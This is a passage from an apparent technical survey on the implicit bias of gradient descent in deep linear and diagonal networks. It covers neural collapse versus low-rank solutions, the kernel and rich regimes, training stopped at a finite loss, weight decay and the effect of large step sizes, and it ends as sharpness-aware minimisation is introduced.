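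Collapse remains a local optimum by the same theorem. Every gap in $S$ is exactly 1, and no gap may shrink. To first order, a small change to $S$ raises the objective in proportion to the total increase in the gaps, so the objective stays the same to first order only if every gap does. Such a change adds the same number to all $K$ scores of an example, which either enlarges an existing singular value or creates a new one. Both raise the objective. A training run close enough to collapse can therefore stay there even though a better solution exists.

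Earlier papers found the same weakness in collapse when training penalises squared weights. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) showed this for squared loss, and Garrod and Keating's *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) showed it for cross-entropy. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) shows that penalising the layers' squared norms amounts to penalising $\sum_i\sigma_i(M)^{2/L}$. The 2026 theorem shows that the weakness arises even without the penalty, because the same sum governs the margin problem of unpenalised training.

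### Why low rank helps

A product of many matrices keeps more of its norm when each factor has few singular values. Suppose that $L$ layers each have Frobenius norm 1, with $r$ equal singular values and matching directions. Each singular value is $r^{-1/2}$, so the product has $r$ singular values of size $r^{-L/2}$ and norm $r^{-(L-1)/2}$. Dividing the norm for collapse, where $r=K-1$, by the norm for a solution of rank $r$ gives

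$$\left(\frac{K-1}{r}\right)^{-(L-1)/2}.$$

The exponent is $-L/2$ in Garrod and colleagues' layer count. With ten classes, rank 2 and five weight matrices (their $L=4$), the ratio is $4.5^{-2}\approx0.05$, so the norm of the collapsed network's scores is about one-twentieth that of the rank-2 network's scores at the same weight norm.

This ratio of 20 overstates the advantage of low rank, because the rank-2 network separates the classes less well for a given score norm. The natural rank-2 arrangement of ten classes is a regular decagon, whose smallest gap is 0.027 times the norm of the score matrix, compared with 0.333 times for collapse. At equal weight norm, the decagon's smallest gap is therefore about 20 × 0.027/0.333 ≈ 1.6 times that of collapse.

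The following table gives the objective $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ for three arrangements of ten classes, all scaled so that the smallest gap is 1.

| Weight matrices | Collapse (rank 9) | Cross-polytope (rank 5) | Decagon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 1,371 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.94 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.60 | 7.38 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.74 | 3.84 |

Other arrangements may do better than all three at some depths.

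### The limit of large depth

As $L$ grows, the objective for a matrix of rank $R$ approaches

$$R+\frac2L\sum_{i=1}^{R}\log\sigma_i .$$

In a very deep network, the solution must therefore have the lowest possible rank and, among solutions of that rank, the smallest product of nonzero singular values. Rank 1 can separate at most two classes. Each column of $uv^T$ is a multiple of $u$, so a class can have the highest score in its own column only if its entry in $u$ is the largest or the smallest. Rank 2 is enough for any number of classes, because they can be placed at different points on a circle.

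Garrod and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the optimal arrangement is a regular polygon, with the classes evenly spaced on the circle. The proof compares only solutions in which all examples of a class have the same scores, the score matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the features have equal norms. Among these solutions, the product of the two singular values is smallest when the smallest angle between classes is as large as possible. Whether a solution outside this family could do better is an open question.

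In experiments with eleven weight matrices, five runs that had reached rank 2 were selected for each number of classes. In all of them, the angles between neighbouring classes matched the regular polygon. Because of this selection, the experiments test the shape of rank-2 solutions but not how often training reaches rank 2. The runs also used explicit regularisation, in the form of a small weight penalty applied for the first two-thirds of training to speed up convergence.

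The polygon is a softmax code, a type of configuration that *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) introduced for networks whose last hidden layer is too narrow for a simplex. A softmax code is a set of $K$ unit vectors in $r$ dimensions that maximises the smallest distance from any vector to the weighted averages of the others. The codes are regular polygons in the plane and simplices when $K\le r+1$. For $r+2\le K\le2r$, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that the codes, which include the cross-polytope, are exactly the sets in which no two vectors form an acute angle.

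Garrod and colleagues suggest that deep networks also reach softmax codes at intermediate ranks. When their networks with five weight matrices ended at rank $r$, the normalised margin closely matched that of a two-matrix network with $r$ hidden neurons. That two-matrix network is known to produce softmax codes. They have no proof at finite depth. The rank also doesn't always determine the code. In four dimensions, six classes can form either a tetrahedron and an opposite pair perpendicular to it, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. With four weight matrices, the objective is 4.88 for the first arrangement and 4.90 for the second.

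### How singular values separate during training

The margin problem lists the possible destinations, and the dynamics decide between them. For balanced layers and any differentiable loss, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, give the growth law

$$\dot s_k=L\,s_k^{2-2/L}\,g_k,\qquad g_k=-u_k^T\,\nabla\mathcal L(M)\,v_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is a singular value of $M$ and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are its output and input directions. This is the equation for a coordinate of a diagonal network, with singular values in place of coordinates. It is generally hard to solve because $u_k$ and $v_k$ turn during training.

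Garrod and colleagues' special starts hold these directions fixed. They require $K$ to be a power of two and take the directions from a Hadamard matrix, which has entries $\pm1$ and perpendicular columns. The 2025 paper proves that cross-entropy gradients then have the same singular directions as the scores, so that only the singular values change. The 2026 paper extends this to any depth. In suitable units, while the balanced singular values $a_i$ are small, they follow

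$$\dot a_i\approx a_i^{2-2/L}(1-a_i).$$

With two weight matrices, the relative growth rate is $1-a_i$, which is higher for smaller values, so unequal values move closer together. With three or more matrices, an initial difference widens while all the values are small, as it does between the coordinates of a diagonal network.

How far the gap between singular values widens depends on the initialisation scale. With three matrices, $a_i^{-1/3}$ falls at nearly the same rate for every $i$. If two singular values start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is about 0.063 when the first reaches 0.1. If they start a thousand times smaller, the second is only about 0.005 at that point. Smaller weights leave more time for the values to separate before the loss starts to limit their growth. Consistent with this, Garrod and colleagues found that larger initial weights led to a higher final rank in simulations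 with four weight matrices.

Later in training, a large singular value reduces its own gradient, which counteracts the separation. Garrod and colleagues calculate that, near collapse, differences between singular values grow until the gap between the correct score and the others reaches $K(1-2/L)$, and shrink afterwards. With 16 classes and three matrices, this gap is about 5.3. The loss per example has by then fallen from 2.77 to 0.07, so collapse is unstable for most of the visible decrease in loss.

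By then a run may be heading elsewhere. For one family of starts with two distinct singular values, the paper proves convergence to the cross-polytope whenever the ratio of the larger to the smaller exceeds

$$\left(\frac K{K-2}\right)^{L/(L-2)} .$$

With 16 classes, this is about 1.49 for three weight matrices and 1.18 for ten, so a smaller initial imbalance is enough in a deeper network.

These results hold only for Hadamard starts, which also limit the solutions that training can reach. A score matrix of this form needs rank at least $\log_2K$ to classify every example correctly, so with more than four classes it cannot become the rank-2 polygon. In experiments with ten classes, small random starts led to the same early separation, but the results have not been proved for such starts.

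### Width, depth and the final rank

Greater width makes the initial singular values more equal. Garrod and colleagues initialize every layer by drawing Gaussian weights of variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the hidden width, and multiplying them by a small factor. They prove that as $d\to\infty$ and the factor goes to zero, the initial velocity of the score matrix approaches a multiple of $S$, the collapsed matrix. This happens because multiplying by a wide Gaussian matrix nearly preserves the lengths of a fixed number of vectors and the angles between them. Since collapse has equal singular values, small deviations from it grow only slowly at first, and the run may reach the region where collapse is stable before they become large. The theorem covers only the initial velocity, so it does not prove this last step.

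Haas and colleagues' analysis of random matrix products supports the same conclusion. For square Gaussian layers, the singular values of the product separate exponentially with depth, but much more slowly at greater width. By their formula, each added layer eventually multiplies the ratio of the first to the ninth singular value by about 2.8 at width 10 and 1.04 at width 100.

Garrod and colleagues measured the effective rank, which equals the ordinary rank when the nonzero singular values are equal and is lower when a few dominate. They trained networks of width 100 on ten classes with five examples each, using five random starts at every depth. The mean effective rank fell as depth increased. With four weight matrices, one run ended at 8.9, close to collapse, and another at 4.3, so the architecture alone did not determine the classifier. Increasing the width raised the final rank. With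 16 classes and Hadamard starts, the average effective rank fell from 15 with two matrices to 4, the minimum for those starts, in very deep networks.

They found similar trends in a nonlinear image classifier, a ResNet-20 followed by fully connected ReLU layers. Adding more of these layers lowered the final rank, more strongly on handwritten digits than on CIFAR10, and widening them generally raised the rank. Networks with lower rank tended to be less accurate on new digits, but some high-rank networks also generalised poorly.

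### Data that are not orthogonal

When the inputs are orthogonal, the singular values of $M$ equal those of the score matrix $MX$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. On general data the two sets differ, and the objective of the margin problem depends only on $M$. Separating classes along a direction in which the inputs barely vary takes large entries in $M$, so equally spaced scores can require a large objective value even at depth 2. The theorem about collapse and its low-rank alternatives therefore does not determine which classifier is optimal for an arbitrary separable dataset.

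For two-layer networks, Soudry and colleagues report a follow-up result by Gunasekar and coauthors, from *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018). Under extra assumptions about how training converges, it connects training with the exponential loss to the matrix with the largest margin relative to the sum of its singular values. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that certain nonlinear networks converge to a form of neural collapse in which the class means are perpendicular. The proof requires small initial weights with a particular structure and data in which inputs from different classes never form an acute angle.

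Much of the other work on many-class training avoids cross-entropy. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), for example, studies deep linear classifiers with squared loss because that loss is easier to analyse. It also finds that depth can strongly separate the growth of different singular directions. But squared loss gives the weights a finite target, so these results do not identify a limiting direction on separable data. For cross-entropy with three or more layers and general inputs, the available guarantee is still Lyu and Li's, which gives only a stationary point. This point may be a saddle or any of several local optima.

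## Stopping at a finite loss

The limits in the preceding sections apply as the loss goes to zero. A practical run stops earlier, often at a loss between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-8}$, when its classifier can still be far from the limit. With a single layer, this happens because the classifier converges slowly, at a rate of $1/\log t$. A deeper network with large starting weights can also spend the whole run approaching a different classifier.

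### Kernel and rich regimes

Suppose that the starting weights of an $L$-layer network have size $\alpha$. Each entry of the end-to-end map is built from products of $L$ weights, so changing every weight by a small fraction $\rho$ changes the map by roughly $L\rho\,\alpha^L$. Raising $w\cdot z_i$ from zero to some value $m$ therefore takes a relative change in the weights of about $m/\alpha^L$. When $\alpha$ is large this change is tiny, and the network's output $f$ stays close to its linearisation at the starting weights $\theta_0$:

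$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x).$$

This model is linear in the weights and uses the vector $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)$ as fixed features of the input. Training is in the kernel regime if it stays close to this model and in the rich regime if it departs from it. The kernel regime is named after the kernel defined by the inner products of these feature vectors.

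The difference matters in the diagonal network with two chains of weights per coordinate, where $w_i=u_{+,i}^L-u_{-,i}^L$ and every weight starts at $\alpha$. The linearised model's features are a multiple of $(x,-x)$, so by the one-layer theorem it converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier at every depth. If the network itself is trained forever, it converges to a stationary point of the $\ell_{2/L}$ margin problem.

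The order in which $\alpha$ and the training time go to infinity determines which of the two we get. Moroshko and colleagues adapt a theorem of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach to show that the network and its linearisation agree over any fixed training time as $\alpha\to\infty$. Taking $\alpha$ to infinity first therefore gives the Euclidean classifier. If the training time goes to infinity first, the weights eventually outgrow their starting values, however large $\alpha$ is, so the linearisation fails and we get the $\ell_{2/L}$ result.

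### One data point

Suppose the two-layer version of this network is trained with the exponential loss on the single point $z=(1,2)$. The max-margin direction is $(1,2)$ under the Euclidean norm and $(0,1)$ under the $\ell_1$ norm, so the ratio $r=w_2/w_1$ measures where the network's direction lies between them. The ratio is 2 in the kernel regime and tends to infinity in the rich limit.

The two layers stay equal, and gradient flow gives

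$$\dot u_{+,i}=z_i\,e^{-w\cdot z}\,u_{+,i},\qquad \dot u_{-,i}=-z_i\,e^{-w\cdot z}\,u_{-,i}.$$

With $s=\int e^{-w\cdot z}\,dt$, the weights are $u_{\pm,i}=\alpha e^{\pm z_is}$, and so

$$w=2\alpha^2(\sinh 2s,\ \sinh 4s).$$

As training proceeds, $s$ grows from zero. Since $\sinh4s=2\sinh2s\cosh2s$, the ratio is $r=2\cosh2s$, which starts at 2. Eliminating $s$ gives

$$w\cdot z=\alpha^2(1+2r)\sqrt{r^2-4}.$$

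The second coordinate is 20 times the first when $w\cdot z$ is about $816\,\alpha^2$. The loss $e^{-w\cdot z}$ is then about $3\times10^{-4}$ if $\alpha=0.1$, $10^{-354}$ if $\alpha=1$ and $10^{-35{,}000}$ if $\alpha=10$. With $\alpha=1$, gradient flow would need more than $10^{350}$ units of time to reach that loss. The next table gives the ratio at losses that a run might reach.

| Loss | $r$ for $\alpha=0.1$ | $r$ for $\alpha=1$ | $r$ for $\alpha=10$ |
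|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 15.0 | 2.18 | 2.00002 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 26.1 | 2.87 | 2.0002 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 36.9 | 3.79 | 2.0008 |

All three runs have the same limit, but for a long time they label some new inputs differently. The point $(-3,1)$ gets the label $-1$ while $r<3$ and $+1$ afterwards. The label changes at a loss of 0.86 for $\alpha=0.1$, $1.6\times10^{-7}$ for $\alpha=1$ and about $10^{-680}$ for $\alpha=10$.

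### The boundary for general data

Moroshko and colleagues show that the same trade-off holds for diagonal networks of any depth $L\ge2$ on any separable data. They let $\alpha$ go to infinity and stop each run at a loss $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\alpha$. If $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $\alpha^L$, the limiting classifier is the Euclidean max-margin one. The boundary of the kernel regime therefore lies at

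$$\varepsilon=\exp(-\Theta(\alpha^L)).$$

At the boundary itself, where $\alpha^L/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tends to a positive constant $\mu$, and under a condition described below, the classifier minimises the penalty

$$Q_\mu(w)=\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\mu}\right),\qquad q(x)=2-\sqrt{4+x^2}+x\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac x2 ,$$

subject to the usual constraints $w\cdot z_n\ge1$. This $q$ is for depth 2. For small $x$ it is about $x^2/4$ and for large $x$ it grows like $|x|\log|x|$, so $Q_\mu$ behaves like the squared Euclidean norm when $\mu$ is large and like the $\ell_1$ norm when $\mu$ is small. At greater depth, the derivative of $q$ is the inverse of the function $(1-x)^{-L/(L-2)}-(1+x)^{-L/(L-2)}$, and the two extremes are the same.

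The depth-2 formula comes from the calculation for one point. With several points, let $s_n=\int e^{-w\cdot z_n}\,dt$. Then $w_i=2\alpha^2\sinh\big(2\sum_ns_nz_{n,i}\big)$, or equivalently

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{w_i}{2\alpha^2}=2\sum_ns_n\,z_{n,i}.$$

The left side is $q'(w_i/\alpha^2)$, so up to scaling, the gradient of the penalty is a combination of data points with non-negative coefficients. This is almost the first-order condition for the minimum of $Q_\mu$, which is convex. The full condition also requires points other than the support vectors to have coefficient zero. This can fail because $s_n$ is a sum over all of training, so a point that was a support vector early on and later stopped being one keeps the coefficient it has accumulated.

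Moroshko and colleagues therefore assume that the support vectors are stable. For every point that is not a support vector of the final classifier, $w\cdot z_n$ must stay larger than the smallest such value in the data by some fixed factor, from before the network leaves the kernel regime until training stops. With one data point, this assumption always holds. In the example above, $w$, rescaled so that $w\cdot z=1$, is an exact minimiser of $Q_\mu$ at every moment and for every $\alpha$, with $\mu=\alpha^2/\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

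#### When the support vectors change

In one of their simulations at depth 2, the Euclidean and $\ell_1$ solutions had different support vectors. The run followed the path of minimisers of $Q_\mu$ until the path's kink at $\mu\approx0.04$, then left the path. Runs with larger $\alpha$ seemed to follow the path slightly further past the kink. It is an open question whether they would follow all of it for a large enough $\alpha$.

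At depth 3 or more, the condition must often fail. When it holds and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ grows faster than $\alpha^L$, the theorem gives the $\ell_1$ classifier, but training forever must converge to a stationary point of the $\ell_{2/L}$ problem. Both can be true only if the $\ell_1$ solution is such a stationary point. On two datasets where it is not, three-layer networks with large $\alpha$ first reached the Euclidean solution and stayed near the $Q_\mu$ path for a while before moving towards the $\ell_{2/3}$ solution. On one of these datasets, a small $\alpha$ led to a different local optimum.

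### Losses that no run reaches

The required losses were also extremely small in simulations. On a dataset of three points in three dimensions, with stable support vectors, a two-layer network with $\alpha=1$ came close to its limit only at a loss near $10^{-434}$. With $\alpha=100$, the network left the kernel regime only at a loss of about $10^{-8700}$, and getting close to the limit would require a loss with about four million zeros after the decimal point. To reach such small losses, Moroshko and colleagues divided each gradient by the loss, so that the steps did not shrink as the loss fell.

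These losses correspond to $\mu=0.001$ for the limit and $\mu=0.5$ for the exit from the kernel regime. The one-point example agrees well with both values. Its ratio has risen only from 2 to 2.04 at $\mu=0.5$, and it reaches 20 at $\mu\approx0.0012$.

Training stops much sooner in ordinary arithmetic. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, point out that standard code for the cross-entropy loss computes $1+e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the gap between the correct score and the others (for two classes, $w\cdot z$). Once $m$ exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 36.7 in 64-bit, the sum rounds to exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient for the correct score become zero. In the example with $\alpha=1$, the ratio is only 3.1 at the 32-bit threshold and 4.3 at the 64-bit one. Their rewritten formula keeps the gradient nonzero until about $m=88$, where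 the ratio would still be only 6.5.

The rounding can affect accuracy in nonlinear networks too. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) trained networks on arithmetic tasks where test accuracy becomes good long after the network has fitted its training data. Using 64-bit numbers in the loss delayed the rounding and raised test accuracy, while 16-bit numbers made it happen earlier and lowered accuracy.

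#### How depth helps

Depth makes the rich limit easier to approach. For the point $(1,2)$ and three layers, the same calculation gives

$$w_i=\alpha^3\left[(1-z_ip)^{-3}-(1+z_ip)^{-3}\right],$$

where $p$ grows from 0 towards $\tfrac12$. The second coordinate grows without limit, but the first never exceeds $7.7\,\alpha^3$. A ratio of 20 now needs $w\cdot z\approx159\,\alpha^3$. With $\alpha=1$ that is a loss of $10^{-69}$, compared with $10^{-354}$ for two layers.

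The gap between depths 2 and 3 is much wider when the two entries of the data point are closer. For $z=(1,1.1)$, reaching a ratio of 20 requires $w\cdot z\approx2\times10^{14}\alpha^2$ at depth 2 and about $9{,}000\,\alpha^3$ at depth 3. In the two-layer network, both coordinates grow exponentially in $s$ at nearly equal rates, so their ratio grows only as the eleventh root of $w\cdot z$. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that, in general, getting within $\delta$ of the $\ell_1$ solution requires $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to be about $\alpha^2e^{1/\delta}$ at depth 2, but only $\alpha^L$ times a power of $1/\delta$ for deeper networks.

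This is still far from practical because, with $\alpha=1$, the three-layer network must reach a loss of $10^{-3900}$ for the point $(1,1.1)$. Smaller starting weights help more, but they take longer to escape from zero.

### Squared loss

With squared loss, the starting scale affects even the final solution. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied the same diagonal networks on regression problems with many exact solutions. They proved that if gradient flow reaches an exact solution, it reaches the one that minimises $Q_\mu$ with $\mu=\alpha^L$. So $\alpha$ determines where the result lies between the solutions with the smallest $\ell_1$ and Euclidean norms, and longer training cannot change it.

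The one-point example shows why. The formula for $w$ holds for any loss that depends only on $w\cdot z$. If the target is $w\cdot z=1$, squared loss stops the growth there, and

$$\alpha^2(1+2r)\sqrt{r^2-4}=1 .$$

The final ratio is 2.01 for $\alpha=1$, 7.0 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 70 for $\alpha=0.01$. A run must start with $\alpha\approx0.035$ to end at a ratio of 20. Under the exponential loss, $w\cdot z$ keeps growing, so a run from any $\alpha$ eventually passes a ratio of 20.

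The two losses also differ in the rich limit, $\alpha\to0$, where squared loss leads to the $\ell_1$ solution at every depth $L\ge2$ and the exponential loss leads to the $\ell_{2/L}$ problem. Woodworth and colleagues show for depth 2 that if the chains for coordinate $i$ start at $\alpha b_i$, the penalty for large $\alpha$ becomes $\sum_iw_i^2/b_i^2$, which favours coordinates with larger starting weights. For small $\alpha$, the penalty tends to the $\ell_1$ norm regardless of the $b_i$.

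Fully connected networks show a similar dependence on the start. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that two-layer networks with infinitesimal starting weights reach the solution of least Euclidean norm, and *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* proves a version for deeper ones. With larger weights the result changes. For two layers and one hidden neuron, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) derives a penalty that contains the starting map $w(0)$. If the layers start balanced, it simplifies to

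$$\|w\|^{3/2}-\tfrac32\,\|w(0)\|^{-1/2}\;w(0)\cdot w .$$

The second term pulls the solution towards the starting direction. This pull never disappears in regression, where $w$ stays finite, but in separable classification $\|w\|$ grows without limit and the first term eventually outweighs the second.

### Weight decay and smoothed labels

Weight decay, which adds $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, can take a network out of the kernel regime in a practical time. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed it for smooth homogeneous networks with large starting weights, zero starting output and small $\lambda$. While the network is in the kernel regime, weight decay shrinks its weights to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ and barely changes their direction. The scale reaches ordinary size at

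$$t\approx\frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

They prove that shortly before this time the classifier is the kernel classifier, and that shortly afterwards the direction of the weights comes close to a stationary point of the weight margin problem. The theorem concerns the limit $\alpha\to\infty$, but it suggests that for $\alpha=100$ and $\lambda=0.001$ the switch would come at about $t=4{,}600$. Without weight decay, the simulated network with $\alpha=100$ had to reach a loss of $10^{-8700}$ first.

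The two-layer diagonal network switches from the Euclidean to the $\ell_1$ margin, and whether this helps depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained one such network on 256 points with 100,000 coordinates, of which only three determined the label. It fitted the training data early but classified new points badly until its test accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. They then trained on 32 points from two classes with a wide Euclidean gap. This time the network reached 100% test accuracy early and the switch reduced it to nearly 50%, so stopping early would have given a better classifier.

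Random label noise can have an effect similar to that of weight decay. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that the noise gradually shrinks the first-layer weights and that, with high probability, every neuron leaves the kernel regime in finite time.

Other changes to the loss keep a network in the kernel regime. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) study very wide networks trained with cross-entropy. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the scores diverge and the linearisation breaks down. They prove that the linearisation remains accurate throughout training if a penalty pulls the weights towards their *starting values*, rather than towards zero as weight decay does. Label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability, also works. If the targets are 0.9 and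 0.1, the loss is smallest at a score gap of $\log9\approx2.2$ and rises beyond it. In the one-point example with $\alpha=1$, the ratio would stop at 2.05.

### Fully connected networks

A fully connected network with one output has the same limit at every depth, the Euclidean max-margin classifier, but it too can start out towards a different one. For two layers, gradient flow moves the end-to-end map according to

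$$\dot w=-\big(\|W_2\|^2I+W_1^TW_1\big)\nabla\mathcal L(w).$$

In the kernel regime, the matrix in brackets stays near its starting value $P$. A change of variables then reduces training to the one-layer case, and the classifier moves toward the separator that minimises $w^TP^{-1}w$ subject to the margin constraints. This separator is the Euclidean solution if $P$ is a multiple of the identity, but can differ otherwise.

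On the example dataset, start with $W_2=0$ and $W_1=\alpha\,\mathrm{diag}(3,1,1)$, so that $P=\alpha^2\mathrm{diag}(9,1,1)$. The kernel classifier minimises $a^2/9+b^2+c^2$, which gives the direction $(9,1,1)$, at 45.8° from $(1,1,1)$. The run has an exact solution. Both data points always have the same $w\cdot z_i$, and with a variable $s$ that grows from zero during training,

$$w\ \propto\ 11\cosh s\,(1,1,1)+8\,(2,-1,-1),\qquad w\cdot z_i=\frac{11}{2\sqrt3}\,\alpha^2\sinh2s .$$

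At a loss of $10^{-6}$, the angle to the max-margin direction is 3.9° for $\alpha=0.1$, 31° for $\alpha=1$ and 45.8° for $\alpha=10$. The network labels the new point $(1,-1,-1)$ as $+1$ until $w\cdot z_i$ reaches about $50\,\alpha^2$, then switches to $-1$, the label the limit theorem predicts. The switch happens at a loss near $2\times10^{-22}$ for $\alpha=1$ and roughly $10^{-2200}$ for $\alpha=10$, so no ordinary run with $\alpha\ge1$ would reach it.

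If the hidden layer has $h$ neurons and the starting weights are independent Gaussians of equal variance, $P$ is close to a multiple of the identity when the network is wide, with relative deviations of order $\sqrt{d/h}$ for $d$ inputs. The kernel and rich regimes therefore favour nearly the same classifier. However, width also makes the kernel regime easier to enter. In a related two-layer model with squared loss, Woodworth and colleagues found that the regime depends on the size of the starting map times the square root of the width, so a wide network can be in the kernel regime even if its starting output is small.

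Recent work on finite training times covers only special cases. For one layer, Bao proves upper and lower bounds of the same form on the time the rough early alignment takes. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the margin is $\gamma$, the guaranteed cosine of the angle to the max-margin direction is only about $\gamma$, or $\sqrt\gamma$ on favourable data. For a margin of 0.1, this cosine is at best 0.32, an angle of about 72°. Alignment in Bao's simulations was better than the guarantee.

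For classification with many classes, the analysis by Garrod and colleagues requires orthogonal inputs and, mostly, special starting weights. From these starts, a measure of the distance to the collapsed solution falls throughout training when the network has two weight matrices, but it can grow without limit in deeper networks. For deep fully connected networks on general separable data, there still seems to be no theorem like that of Moroshko and colleagues, giving the classifier as a function of the starting scale and the loss at which training stops.

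## How step size and optimiser change the answer

The results so far apply to gradient flow, or to gradient descent with steps small enough to behave like it. In practice, training often uses steps so large that the loss oscillates, or an optimiser that does not step along the gradient. With one layer, large steps leave the limiting classifier unchanged, but some optimisers change it. Fewer theorems cover networks with several layers, where the limiting classifier also depends on the architecture.

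### Large steps on one layer

The sharpness of a loss is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. If the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, every step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss. Practical networks often train with the sharpness near $2/\eta$, a regime called the edge of stability.

Wu and coauthors proved in 2023 that gradient descent on one layer with the logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction at any constant step size. For example, the points $z_1=(1,4)$ and $z_2=(1,-2)$ have max-margin direction $(1,0)$. With the loss averaged over the two points, any step size below about 0.79 guarantees that the loss falls. The following run starts from zero with a step size of 20.

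| Step | $w$ | $w\cdot z_1$ | $w\cdot z_2$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | (10, 10) | 50 | −10 | 5 |
| 2 | (20, −10) | −20 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | (30, 30) | 150 | −30 | 15 |
| 4 | (40, 10) | 80 | 20 | $10^{-9}$ |

A step that corrects one point overshoots and misclassifies the other. But both points have a positive first coordinate, so $w_1$ grows at every step until it is large enough to keep both correctly classified. After that, the sharpness is tiny and the loss falls steadily.

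The large-step run reaches a loss of $10^{-9}$ in four steps, but its direction is still 14° from the limit and its margin is 0.49, compared with a maximum of 1. Gradient flow from the same start is within 0.3° at that loss, but takes about $10^9$ units of time to reach it. The large-step run would need roughly $7\times10^{17}$ more steps to remove its leftover component. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect. When the support vectors do not span all the directions in the data, large steps can amplify components perpendicular to the max-margin direction, and these components persist at any finite time.

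How long can the unstable phase last? Wu and coauthors showed in 2024 that it ends within a number of steps proportional to $\eta$, after which the loss falls roughly like $1/(\eta t)$. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, reduce the bound to a power of $\log\eta$ for large enough $\eta$, with an exponent that depends on the margin and the rank of the data. In two dimensions, Crawshaw and Liu had found a bound that does not depend on $\eta$ at all, and they conjectured the same for every dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved this. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and a small enough margin, the worst case grows like

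$$(\log\eta)^{\min(n-2,\,d-2)} .$$

In their hard datasets, a point that contributes almost nothing to the current step repeatedly becomes important again.

Training on the example dataset has no unstable phase. Since $z_1\cdot z_2=1$ is positive, a step that lowers the loss on one point also lowers it on the other, so the total loss falls whatever the step size. Gong and Li note that this happens whenever all the products $z_i\cdot z_j$ are non-negative.

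### Large steps with several layers

Depth makes a network reach the edge of stability at smaller steps. Ghosh and colleagues, who factorise a matrix under squared loss, show that the sharpness at a balanced minimum is

$$L\,\sigma^{2-2/L},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the target. For $\sigma=4$ this is 8 with two layers and about 19 with three. A step of 0.12, for which $2/\eta\approx16.7$, is therefore stable at depth 2 and makes the weights oscillate at depth 3. The balanced minima are also the flattest, meaning that they have the lowest sharpness, which fits the earlier finding that large steps can remove the imbalance between layers.

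On separable data this effect is limited, because the sharpness goes to zero with the loss and the oscillations stop. In a network with two layers of one weight each, $a$ and $b$, trained with the logistic loss on the single point $z=1$, each step multiplies the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2\ell'(ab)^2$, which soon approaches 1. From $a=1$ and $b=0$, steps of size 1 reduce the imbalance from 1 to about 0.57, where it stays. Steps of size 4 overshoot and leave it at about −2.3, so the weights end up less balanced than they began.

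Work on step size in diagonal networks mostly concerns regression. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) proves convergence for any number of layers and characterises the solution if the steps stay within certain bounds. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites earlier theory in which large steps improve the solution that stochastic gradient descent reaches in sparse regression but worsen the one that full-batch gradient descent reaches. In regression the weights converge to a finite solution, so an early effect of the step size can last, whereas on separable data the weights may grow until that effect is negligible.

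*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes existing theory on neural network classification as mostly limited to gradient flow or to steps small enough for the loss to fall steadily. Cai and colleagues' theorem on non-homogeneous networks allows arbitrarily large steps, but only once the loss is already small. A fully connected linear network with one output should still reach the max-margin classifier if its loss becomes that small. No theorem seems to cover the training of a deep linear network from its starting weights through an unstable phase.

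### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step it moves the weights $\theta$ to a nearby point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

The perturbation $\varepsilon$ has size $\rho$, the perturbation radius. In $\ell_2$-SAM, the usual version, $\varepsilon = \rho\,\nabla\mathcal L/\|\nabla\mathcal L\|$. In $\ell_\infty$-SAM, $\varepsilon = \rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mathcal L)$, which changes every weight by the same amount.

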